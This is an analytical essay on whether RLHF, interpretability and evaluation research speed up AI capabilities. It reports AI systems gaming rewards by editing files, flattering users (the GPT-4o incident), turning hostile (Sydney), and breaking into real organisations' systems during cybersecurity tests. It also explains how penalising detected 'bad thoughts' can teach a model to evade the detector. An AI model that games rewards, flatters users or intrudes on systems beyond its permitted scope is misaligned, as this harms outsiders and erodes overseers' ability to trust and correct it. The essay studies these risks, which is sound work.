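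Christiano's second claim is that RLHF did little to speed up AI. He thought that imitation worked nearly as well, that RLHF was not yet important to companies' revenue, and that others would have developed it by the time it was. One commenter objected that if others would have built RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they did harm. Christiano answered that most science matters because it makes things happen sooner or differently, and that the size of the harms has to be compared with the size of the benefits. He argued that safety researchers had built RLHF before it mattered commercially, which left time to start on the next problem. They had also steered companies towards a cleaner method than the hacks the companies might otherwise have used.

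That answer is consistent, since a head start can help a small research community a lot while barely affecting products. But it depends on the researchers making good use of the head start, which his concession casts doubt on. Critics also doubted that others would have built RLHF soon. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the defence appeared, said that no other company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good. This didn't persuade Habryka, because Schulman was also motivated partly by safety. Habryka wanted an example of a team with no connection to Christiano's circle.

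Christiano's third claim is that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang. People would have underestimated AI systems for longer, so progress would have been slower for a while and then faster and more abrupt once they noticed their mistake. He makes the same argument about spending. He would much rather see the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because spending that starts from a low level can grow very quickly. Here too, he values time more once researchers have nearly dangerous systems to study. Overall, he thinks these effects cancel most of what the world would gain by avoiding RLHF.

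One critic asked whether it would be better to hold back and then agree not to rush once the overhang became obvious. He also doubted that more advanced AI makes safety work easier, since reckless people get the same tools. Another critic was glad that the world had started to respond to AI but thought it would have done so later anyway, after slow, serial research had more time to progress. The extra time would be valuable if governments or companies could agree to go slowly at that later point, but an overhang is dangerous if no one can enforce restraint.

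Christiano's own account of ChatGPT also limits this argument. He says that ChatGPT made such an impression because people had not realised how good language models were, and that they would probably have found out by the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months later. An overhang could not have grown much in that time, so closing it early did little good or harm. If GPT-4 needed RLHF to impress people, however, the overhang would have lasted longer without RLHF, and closing it early would have done more of both.

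Some critics also argued that RLHF hides problems, because it trains away behaviour that looks bad and leaves behaviour that looks fine but is not. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without it, or with deliberately weak supervision, to study what goes wrong. He also thought it unrealistic to expect companies without RLHF to look for deep solutions, since they had plenty of other superficial fixes to try first.

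He does not defend all research on RLHF, and wants each project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure, such as a model not giving users information it seems to have. One participant in the wider debate thought RLHF had done little to speed up commercial AI, but said he would still regard a new paper that doubled RLHF's data efficiency as basically a capabilities paper.

### The $10 billion estimate

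Habryka said he was very confused by the claim, made so soon after ChatGPT's release, that RLHF did not matter much to revenue. He thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he credited this mostly to RLHF because he considered it the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

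Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable. AI investment also depended on GPT-3, better chips, Google's decisions and much else. He thought that if Habryka credited every cause with such a large effect, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. He asked how much total investment Habryka had in mind for 2023.

Habryka guessed that AI investment was $200–500 billion, including what companies like Google and Microsoft spent internally. He thought it varied by about 50 percent from year to year and that about half of this variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on which products took off. His figure of $10 billion was 8 to 20 percent of that amount, which seemed reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

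Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly. An extra $10 billion on a total of $200–500 billion is an increase of 2–5 percent, which he said he was probably happy to agree with. He also corrected the statistics in Habryka's favour. When causes are independent, their variances add, rather than the sizes of their effects. If total investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred separate causes could each move it by $10 billion, since √(100 × 10²) = 100.

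The total was still a guess, and another commenter thought it looked inflated. He calculated that if four big technology companies invested $50 billion each, each could hire about 55,000 people, although they employed only 100,000 to 200,000 each. He guessed that the big companies would invest about $50 billion combined. An extra $10 billion would be a larger increase relative to a smaller total, but also harder to believe.

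The two men then estimated how much sooner the extra investment would bring AGI. Christiano guessed that a 2–5 percent increase in total investment would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only one year. Overall, he thought AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment and might speed it up three to five times as much per dollar. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

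These figures are for ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only part of the effect. Habryka attributed at least half of it to RLHF, which gives at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought OpenAI could have done almost as well without RLHF. Even half of his estimate would be two weeks at most.

At the ten-to-one rate in Christiano's general estimate, losing even two weeks would cancel 20 weeks of work by the whole safety field, and losing 4 to 8 weeks would cancel 40 to 80. Someone who accepts Habryka's figure can justify early RLHF only by believing it was worth about a year of the field's other work. That is hard to believe if the follow-up methods could not have worked until later.

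Christiano estimated his own effect separately in a footnote he added long after the post. He made a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in 2017–2020, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that time and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer (0.3 percent of four years is about four days). He did not consider even a week's acceleration a major harm, because people were doing so little in 2018 to reduce the risk.

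### Whether imitation would have been enough

By the end of the exchange, the two men agreed much more closely on the amount of money than on how much of it to attribute to RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He attributed its success mainly to the easy-to-use chat format and to the public not having noticed the progress since GPT-3. Another commenter pointed out that developers already had access to a version of GPT-3.5 that followed instructions, and it had not become popular in the same way.

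Comparing two of OpenAI's models seemed like a way to test how much RLHF helped. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 with supervised training and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. One user had run small Turing tests with the older model and found it unimpressive, but within a day he thought ChatGPT was much better at conversation.

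This test has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI may have used different data or other improvements for the newer model, so RLHF might not explain the whole difference. Second, the older model learned from outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, which some people would call a form of RLHF. The comparison therefore shows, at best, what the reinforcement learning step added, not how well a company could have done without any human ratings.

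Habryka put more weight on controlling what a chatbot says. Earlier chatbots had failed largely because they said offensive things, and he thought RLHF was much better at preventing that. If he was right, comparing ordinary answers would miss most of RLHF's commercial value, because companies decide whether to release a product partly based on how badly it could embarrass them.

In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine Bing. It called itself Sydney and soon became notorious for its hostility to users. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that Sydney showed what the next best method could achieve after a few months. He considered the result economically unviable.

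Sydney is weak evidence for this, partly because the account of its training was a guess. Gwern noted that Sydney could search the web and that some users were creating pages to steer it, a problem the earlier comparisons had not covered. Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and an early Google chatbot did not, even though neither had used RLHF. Habryka found that explanation plausible but was sceptical, and offered to bet that if Microsoft relied on more supervised training alone, the product would still fail much more catastrophically than ChatGPT. Sydney does show that a large company could get supervised training badly wrong and release the result anyway, which makes it harder to argue that the lack of RLHF was all that kept companies from launching chatbots.

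Some critics think RLHF makes a model more dangerous than imitation does, because it trains the model to pursue results rather than just predict text. Several of their examples were misleading. A well-known post about odd, repetitive behaviour was about text-davinci-002, which was trained with supervised learning, not RLHF. Researchers at Anthropic found that the answers of RLHF models expressed a desire for self-preservation, but large models without RLHF gave much the same answers. Christiano thought that an RLHF model and an equally useful imitation model probably differed little in danger, and that only experiments could settle the question.

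### How much the race matters

Apart from the lost time, Habryka worried most that ChatGPT had brought more companies into the race. He considered Google and Microsoft much less careful than the existing AGI companies and expected regulation to be much harder with both committed. Another commenter replied that big companies often support regulation because they can afford to comply and their smaller rivals cannot. He added that a sudden wave of disruptive products might make the public more willing to support strict rules.

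A single company's choices may matter less now that there are so many competitors. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, from July 2026, guesses that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10 percent, because its staff would go elsewhere and cloud providers would find other customers. This supports Christiano's view that AI depends more on underlying conditions than on single events. But the guess applies to 2026, when many companies were already in the race. If ChatGPT helped create that race, as Habryka believed, the choice to release it in 2022 could have mattered far more than any one company's choice does now.

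### Reinforcement learning since the debate

Reinforcement learning has since become much more important. The lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* traces its development from ChatGPT to OpenAI's o1 and other reasoning models in 2024, then to o3, Claude Code and other agents in 2025. RLHF is still in use. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues call it the standard paradigm for aligning language models with human preferences.

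But much of the newer training does not need human comparisons. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the model solved a maths problem or whether its code passes the tests. Companies could have used this kind of training without RLHF, so critics can't simply count reasoning models as part of the harm RLHF did. RLHF may still have helped by giving companies experience and software for reinforcement learning on language models, but how much time that saved is very uncertain.

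RLHF fixed many of the basic problems of models that only predict text, but by 2023 researchers had documented models that still made things up, flattered their users and gave in to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made it noticeably more flattering, to the point that it encouraged anger and impulsive actions. According to *OpenAI GPT-4o sycophancy incident traced to user-feedback reward signal* (2026), OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI's promise to treat problems with model behaviour as seriously as other safety issues. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so in this case the fault was visible enough to correct, as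 Christiano would have hoped.

RLHF also has to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Oko and colleagues discuss an earlier result that, when users want different things, the average user can end up far worse off than under the best possible model. The gap can grow exponentially with how strongly people's choices reflect their preferences. Oko and colleagues study a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards, and their subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

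None of this would reassure someone who thinks that obedient AI is itself the danger. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities and does nothing about how easily they can be misused. People can reuse the techniques behind safe models to build less safe ones. He cites an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model much more helpful for creating pandemic agents. Nielsen therefore thinks better control over a model does little to offset the harm of faster progress, whereas Christiano saw that control as the purpose of the work.

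Christiano also expected reinforcement learning to create its own dangers. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023, he described models that learn to deceive or overpower people because doing so earns reward. He said that GPT-4 showed only weak examples, such as changing a file to get a higher reward, and that GPT-5 could plausibly show compelling ones. Willison (2026) suggested that OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face happened while the company was training a model with verifiable rewards. He inferred this from OpenAI's timeline, which mentioned a new training run. If he is right, the incident is a serious warning about reinforcement learning, though not about RLHF in particular.

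That same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". According to the newsletter thezvi, which reproduced the remark, this may have been the main reason for such a forceful response. Christiano had predicted that researchers would do most of the effective safety work once they had systems like these to study. The slowdown partly supports him, but it also shows that OpenAI had built models this advanced without knowing how to make them reliably safe.

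It is unclear whether Christiano or Habryka has changed his mind since. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% when he saw the UBS figures. In his late footnote, Christiano still thought that RLHF was great and that people overestimated how much difference it made.

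## Interpretability: measuring the side effects and deciding what to publish

Critics of interpretability mostly worry about harm that may not have happened yet, whereas critics of RLHF can point to a product that changed the industry. Knowing what happens inside a model could help researchers catch one that deceives people. But engineers who understand how a system works can usually improve it, so the same knowledge might help companies build stronger models.

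In 2023 the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan described how interpretability research could advance AI capabilities. An attempt to make a network easier to understand might also make it more capable, though they knew of no case where it had. A finding might give someone else the idea for a better design. Good tools might speed up ordinary development, because a team that can check whether a model has learned a concept can correct its training sooner.

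Most past advances in AI capabilities came from broad ideas and trial and error, not from a detailed understanding of networks. Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that interpretability has contributed little to capabilities because it isn't yet good enough to help much. One researcher they consulted wants to understand language models well enough to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand. He thinks alignment needs about that much understanding, and he expects it to also bring large gains in capability, since developers found today's designs largely by guesswork.

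But Stephen Casper, another researcher they consulted, pointed out that many techniques for making a network easier to interpret also make it perform worse.

### H3 and Hyena

People who think the harm has already begun usually cite H3 and Hyena, two language model designs that use alternatives to attention. Attention is the part of a standard model (a transformer) that compares each token, a word or piece of a word, with the others in the text, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. The computation H3 and Hyena need grows roughly as n log n, where n is the length. If a text grows from about 2,000 tokens to about 65,000, attention needs about 1,000 times as much computation, while H3 and Hyena need roughly 47 times as much.

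H3 is a state space model, a type of model that reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of it. These models were efficient on long texts but worse than transformers at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) investigated why, using two small tests related to Anthropic's work on induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that continue patterns from earlier in the text. In the induction head test, a special symbol appears twice in a sequence, and the model must recall what followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and must answer "2" when it sees "a" again.

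Two older state space designs scored 35.6 and 6.8 percent on the induction head test, where attention scored 100 percent and random guessing scores 5. Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs couldn't store what came after a particular event or compare distant tokens. They built a layer called H3 that does both. It keeps a short record of recent tokens and a longer-lasting memory, and multiplies signals to make comparisons. H3 scored 100 percent on the induction head test and 99.8 percent on associative recall.

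H3 also did better than the older designs on real text, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Among models with about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), H3 had a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 24.0 and 24.9 for the older designs and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers reached 19.6, but one of the older designs reached 19.8 with the same two attention layers. Most of the hybrid's advantage over the transformer therefore came from mixing two kinds of layer, and the new layer added only 0.2 points. Some of H3's speed also came from an algorithm that used the chips more efficiently, which had nothing to do with interpretability.

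A few months later, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) made the tests harder and used them to identify the properties of attention that a replacement should keep. At 335 million parameters, its model, Hyena, matched a transformer's perplexity with 20 percent less training computation. On texts of 64,000 tokens, it ran 100 times faster than a highly optimised version of attention. The results are impressive, but Hyena's language tests stopped below a billion parameters, and H3's at 2.7 billion.

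Hobbhahn and Chan say that the researchers behind two capabilities papers, H3 and Hyena, confirmed that Anthropic's work was a core motivation, so interpretability did have some influence. The size of that influence is less clear, because Fu and colleagues were already looking for a replacement for attention and credit a different source for the associative recall test. The two papers share three authors, so they are closer to one line of research than to two independent cases.

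Some commenters also thought the papers were weak evidence because nothing had come of them. One said that researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, but none had lasted as models grew. He cited the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to overtake those that rely on clever structure. He did not find this very reassuring, though, because if few advances last, each failure is little evidence about the danger, and a single success could still matter a great deal.

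The claim that nothing came of them now looks too strong. Tri Dao, who worked on both designs, later co-developed Mamba, a state space model that builds on H3. Companies such as AI21, IBM and NVIDIA have since released models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Leading developers rarely publish their designs, so outsiders can't tell whether the strongest models use these ideas. Even if they do, interpretability would deserve only part of the credit, because most of the work was engineering.

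### Using interpretability to train models

*Features as Rewards* (2026) is a more direct case. It describes a way to train models on open questions, where a program can't easily check the answer as it can in maths or coding. The method uses a probe, a formula that estimates a property from a model's internal activity. Researchers fit the probe to labelled examples, then use its output as a reward in training. The probe can be very simple and needs relatively few examples, because the model has already learned the features the probe uses.

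If this works well, developers could use it to make models more truthful, and to make products more helpful on tasks where they have had no cheap training signal. The interpretability method is itself a training method, so the side effect doesn't depend, as it did with H3, on someone reading an interpretability paper and getting an idea for a different project. That makes the side effect easier to see, but a published method is not evidence that companies have used it to train their strongest models.

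Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to use interpretability to control what a model learns in training, an approach it calls intentional design. It calls training "an astronomically expensive lottery ticket", because developers choose the data and the goal without knowing what the model will learn. Better control could prevent dangerous behaviour, but it could also help a company get a more capable model from the same training.

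Critics of this plan worry more about losing a safety tool than about gains in capability. *goodfire and training on interpretability* explains that if developers detect a "bad thought" inside a model and penalise it, the model may learn to have the same thought in a form that the detector misses. The detector would then be useless, and people might wrongly conclude that the model had become safe.

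Goodfire seems to be trying to split a training update into parts with recognisable meanings and apply only the parts it wants, rather than only penalising what a detector finds. One critic replied that this works only if developers can identify every part and interpret it correctly, because otherwise the pressure moves to whatever they don't understand. A commenter on *goodfire and training on interpretability* thinks that there are good and bad ways to connect interpretability to rewards, and that the field needs a theory to tell them apart. Until someone has one, developers could keep some detectors out of training and use them only for testing, so that the model is under no direct pressure to evade them.

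### Measuring the side effect

These arguments depend heavily on guesses about how people will use a finding. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to measure side effects instead. For each new safety method, researchers would measure how much it improves a safety score, then how it affects general abilities, using measures such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, or scores in Atari games. The method passes if it improves safety more than a general gain in ability would have. A more cautious researcher would keep only methods that raise the safety score and leave general ability about the same.

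Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, which flags inputs unlike those a model saw in training. Ordinary models that recognise images more accurately also tend to detect anomalies better. But if that trend continued until models recognised every image correctly, their detection score would reach only about 88 percent, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Better detection methods could close the remaining gap without making the model more capable.

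Suppose each extra point of accuracy normally brings half a point of detection. A new method adds 4 points of accuracy and 6 points of detection. The trend explains 2 of those 6 points, and the other 4 are due to the method. The method passes the basic test but fails the cautious one because it also raised accuracy.

Supporters of the proposal think researchers can usually meet even the cautious standard. They say that almost no papers on resistance to adversarial inputs (inputs designed to fool a model) have improved accuracy on ordinary inputs. Much of the work on anomaly detection leaves the model unchanged and only improves the method for reading its outputs. Supporters don't want researchers to make models less capable on purpose, because companies would be less likely to use the results. They also accept that gains in capability might become worth the risk if safety research could no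 longer progress without them.

### What "Safetywashing" found

Hendrycks later helped apply a similar idea to safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether generally more capable models also score higher on safety tests. If so, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

They calculated the answer in three steps:

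1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put all the scores on the same scale.
2. They found the weighted combination of those scores that varied most between models. It explained about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as a single capabilities score.
3. They compared the order of the models on that score with their order on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −100 percent means the reverse order.

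They counted any correlation under 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. In every row below, a higher safety score means a safer result.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising strong AI | 88.8% |
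| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

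Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capabilities or the amount of computation used in training. It is at least as important that more capable models were more sycophantic and contained more knowledge that could help someone make weapons, so developers can't expect to solve those problems by making models larger.

The answer can depend heavily on the formula, as two measures of calibration show. Suppose one model is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time, and another is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds a term equal to p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. That term is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Across chat models,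 the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure without the extra term.

Ren and colleagues conclude that verbal arguments are a poor way to tell which topics are separate from capabilities. Their calibration example supports this well, since few people would guess the result from the names of the two measures. They recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capabilities.

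Their correlations still don't measure capabilities externalities. They show that stronger models tend to score higher on a test such as TruthfulQA, not that work on truthfulness makes models stronger. A researcher could raise a given model's score without changing its general ability. Ren and colleagues answer that researchers tend to stop holding general ability constant once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, they say Google DeepMind reported one part of a bias test as a safety result, although the test's creators had included that part only for comparison.

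The sample is also small. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 30 percent is compatible with a true value from about −10 to 60 percent, by a standard rough calculation. The uncertainty is probably larger, because several models came from the same families.

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole study on current models, but *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a related problem when it tested four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024–25. On one benchmark, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results. The three benchmarks with the most data also ranked the same 18 models differently. Two of them seemed to conflict when only seven models were compared (a correlation of −64 percent), but the correlation nearly disappeared with 18 (2 percent).

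*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found a similar pattern across 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same capability generally gave the same models the top scores, while tests with the same safety label often didn't. This may be because a word like "bias" covers several different things, so the different results don't prove that the tests are bad. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) applied the 2024 study's code to nine benchmarks and found that many of them were only weakly related, apart from three tests of resistance to jailbreaks.

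This weakens the proposal to keep methods that raise only the safety score. A method might pass with one safety test and fail with another of the same name. Researchers would need to choose several tests for each kind of safety before seeing the results.

### What these tests miss

Even good tests would miss some of the main ways that safety research speeds up AI. Anthropic's work on induction heads explained existing models and didn't offer a way to improve them, so testing before and after would have shown no change in either score. Yet the work helped to inspire H3 and Hyena. Ren and colleagues don't cover interpretability, because transparency research had no well-established benchmarks.

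The effect of teaching is also hard to measure. University courses use interpretability articles to explain how networks work. One participant in the debate said he would hire leading interpretability researchers if he wanted to build AGI as fast as possible. Another replied that engineers learn much more from practical advice about finding bugs and using software libraries. They discussed a bet on whether good engineers would put any interpretability article among the ten most useful things to read, but neither had data.

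The tests also don't measure commercial usefulness. If offensive answers held back earlier chatbots, as Habryka argued, a method that prevents them can make a product possible without making the model more capable. Research on jailbreak resistance might therefore have this effect, even though the slightly negative correlation between jailbreak resistance and capabilities makes it look like an ideal topic for a cautious researcher. Supporters of measurement accept that safer systems reach the market sooner, but they consider the effect very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. The history of ChatGPT suggests that it can sometimes be large.

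Benchmarks also wouldn't record investment. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire announced its plan for intentional design alongside a $150 million investment that valued the company at $1.25 billion. The $150 million is less than 0.1 percent of the $200–500 billion that Habryka guessed for total AI investment in 2023. Even if it were all new money for capabilities, it would have sped up AI very little, and some of it will pay for safety work.

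The two-score test is therefore most useful for methods that change a model directly, such as new kinds of training. It can show that a supposed safety method is mostly a capabilities method, but passing the test doesn't show that the work is harmless.

### Whether to publish

If nobody can measure these effects beforehand, researchers have to decide how widely to share a finding while its consequences are uncertain. Hobbhahn and Chan think there is no general answer. They expect publication to help unless a finding advances capabilities more than alignment, and they would judge each project separately:

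- A basic discovery about how networks work carries the most risk, because it could change how people design or train them.
- A method for detecting something inside a model is usually less risky.
- More evidence for an earlier finding carries very little risk.

Researchers can also choose their audience. They can send a private document to a few trusted people, post on a forum where many readers care about alignment, release a paper online or present it at a large conference. Wider audiences bring more recognition and criticism, but also include more people who mainly want to improve capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan advise caution with major findings because nobody can take back something already on the internet. They add that a few findings will have most of the impact, so someone who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

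Soares would keep more of the research private. He supports interpretability and guesses that the field is not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. But he expects that if interpretability succeeds well enough to matter, it will produce serious capability gains before it produces enough safety. He would like researchers at different organisations to form a network, share findings freely within it and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He thinks it is much more important to keep direct capabilities research private than interpretability research.

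His proposal would keep some benefits of open research, but it needs a way to decide whom to trust. One supporter suggested invitation-only workshops and a website where researchers choose who can read their work, perhaps with a legal promise not to use it for capabilities. He had no good solution for independent researchers and small organisations, who might struggle to find a group they could trust. The promise would also be hard to enforce, because someone who had read about an idea could later use it without meaning to.

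Both sides point out that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability. Supporters of publishing say a new result therefore helps interpretability proportionally much more. Opponents say more people are therefore ready to use any result to build stronger models. Neither conclusion follows from the numbers alone. If capabilities researchers have plenty of good ideas, one more will make little difference to them, while alignment researchers with few promising ideas may gain a lot. Publishing is more dangerous if capabilities research is also short of ideas.

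Secrecy hurts a small field. New researchers can't join work they don't know about, academics need publications to build a career, and outside criticism catches mistakes. Several people in the debate compared interpretability to software, which improves because thousands of users complain about it and fix small faults. One argued that if good tools were freely available in five years, he would accept capabilities being six months further ahead, because everyone could then look inside their models and would do so. That trade is reasonable if the tools can reveal dangerous behaviour, but bad if they mainly help developers improve performance.

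Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thinks deciding what to research matters more than deciding who gets to see the results. If publishing a result would do harm, he thinks the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He considers "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard for a field that wants to grow, and would mainly ask whether a result directly helps capabilities researchers without improving anyone's understanding of models. He also thinks newcomers worry far too much, since a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to produce a real advance. Casper agrees that people should often avoid work that is too risky to publish, and adds that anyone who does such work should have no financial stake in the results.

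Others prefer narrower questions. One critic of the field notes that Anthropic's broad study of transformers inspired H3, whereas researchers who wanted to understand models' values found a way to change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity. He concludes that researchers should study values and other topics closely tied to alignment. But two examples are weak evidence for a general rule, and another participant objected that narrow projects may miss problems nobody has thought to look for.

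### Secrecy in practice

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced a much stricter policy. It would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. One aim was to let its researchers think without asking whether each new idea was safe to share. By the end of 2020 the institute had concluded that the research was progressing too slowly, and it later moved its main effort to policy and public communication. Outsiders can't judge whether the secrecy prevented harm or contributed to the slow progress, because they never saw most of the results.

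Most interpretability research is far more open. Anthropic published its work on induction heads even though it competes to build advanced models, and Goodfire describes its plans for training in public. But a rule about publication doesn't control what a company does with its own findings. Some critics suspect Anthropic's interpretability team feels pressure to produce results that help the rest of the company. Others think the team chooses its own topics and the pressure comes mostly through hiring and workplace culture. People who worry about the side effects of interpretability therefore also need to consider who inside the company can use a finding, even if it's never published.

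Companies also keep research secret for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important work on generative AI. Soares wants capabilities research to become private first, and competition seems to be pushing some companies in that direction. A six-month embargo delays rivals' access to an advance, but the company that made it can use it immediately.

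## Evaluations, benchmarks and AI systems that do safety research

Secrecy makes less sense for evaluations than for interpretability, because a test of a dangerous ability is most useful when governments, rival companies and the public learn the result. The safety purpose of evaluations is also clearer, since an evaluator wants to know how dangerous a model is and has no need to improve it. But a published test can still show developers what to improve, and the test itself can go wrong.

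### ARC Evals and AutoGPT

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without human help. The team gave GPT-4 software that let it run code and hand tasks to copies of itself. OpenAI described the test in GPT-4's system card, the safety document published with the model, and reported that the versions ARC tested were bad at gathering resources and copying themselves. About two weeks later, a developer released AutoGPT, a free program that gives a language model a goal and lets it plan steps and use tools without further instructions.

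That spring Soares asked people to stop advancing capabilities, and in the debate that followed one commenter suggested that the system card had inspired AutoGPT. The commenter's only evidence was the claim that AutoGPT's developers had read the card. The commenter also thought it had made a difference of a few weeks at most, because others, such as the makers of the toolkit LangChain, were already building similar things.

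Even a few weeks is probably too high an estimate of how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive, as opposed to programs like AutoGPT. Such programs only reduce an overhang of abilities that existing models already have, and they soon run into the models' limits. ARC's team, which later became the independent organisation METR, built four simple agents. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) found that these agents could complete only the easiest of 12 tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help. Developers mainly needed better models, which the system card didn't help them build.

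Soares said his request did not cover alignment researchers who occasionally advance capabilities as a side effect. Another participant objected that anyone who read the request could claim to be in that group. Even evaluators are hard to classify. They have to get the best performance they can out of a model, since a half-hearted attempt would make a dangerous model look safe, and whatever they learn is also useful to people who build products.

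### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2 percent, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but Epoch disclosed this only when OpenAI announced o3. The Decoder, citing a post by an Epoch contractor, reports that the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote problems still did not know at that point that OpenAI was involved.

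The contractor's post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, argued that people should know their work might be used for capabilities before they agree to do it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership sooner. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and has the solutions to all but 50. The contract required Epoch to get permission before naming OpenAI publicly, but it didn't stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and many of them never learned this.

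Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept that agreement, it could have used the problems to compare versions of a model and decide which training methods to keep. The comparisons would have been useful mainly for detecting large improvements. By a rough calculation, with 300 problems and a score near 25 percent, two versions would have to differ by about seven points before the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

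OpenAI could have hired mathematicians itself to write a private test, so Epoch's help probably saved it little time. But then outsiders would have had no way to check OpenAI's claims. Epoch can test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the results, and OpenAI can't have tuned its models to the 50 solutions it doesn't have. But some of the people who worked on FrontierMath might have refused if they had known who was paying.

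### Tests that harmed outsiders

An evaluation can also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models broke into the real systems of three organisations in total. Anthropic had meant the models to attack fictional targets without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner left them connected.

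In the most serious case, a model obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The third model broke into a company's application but stopped when it worked out that the target was real. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

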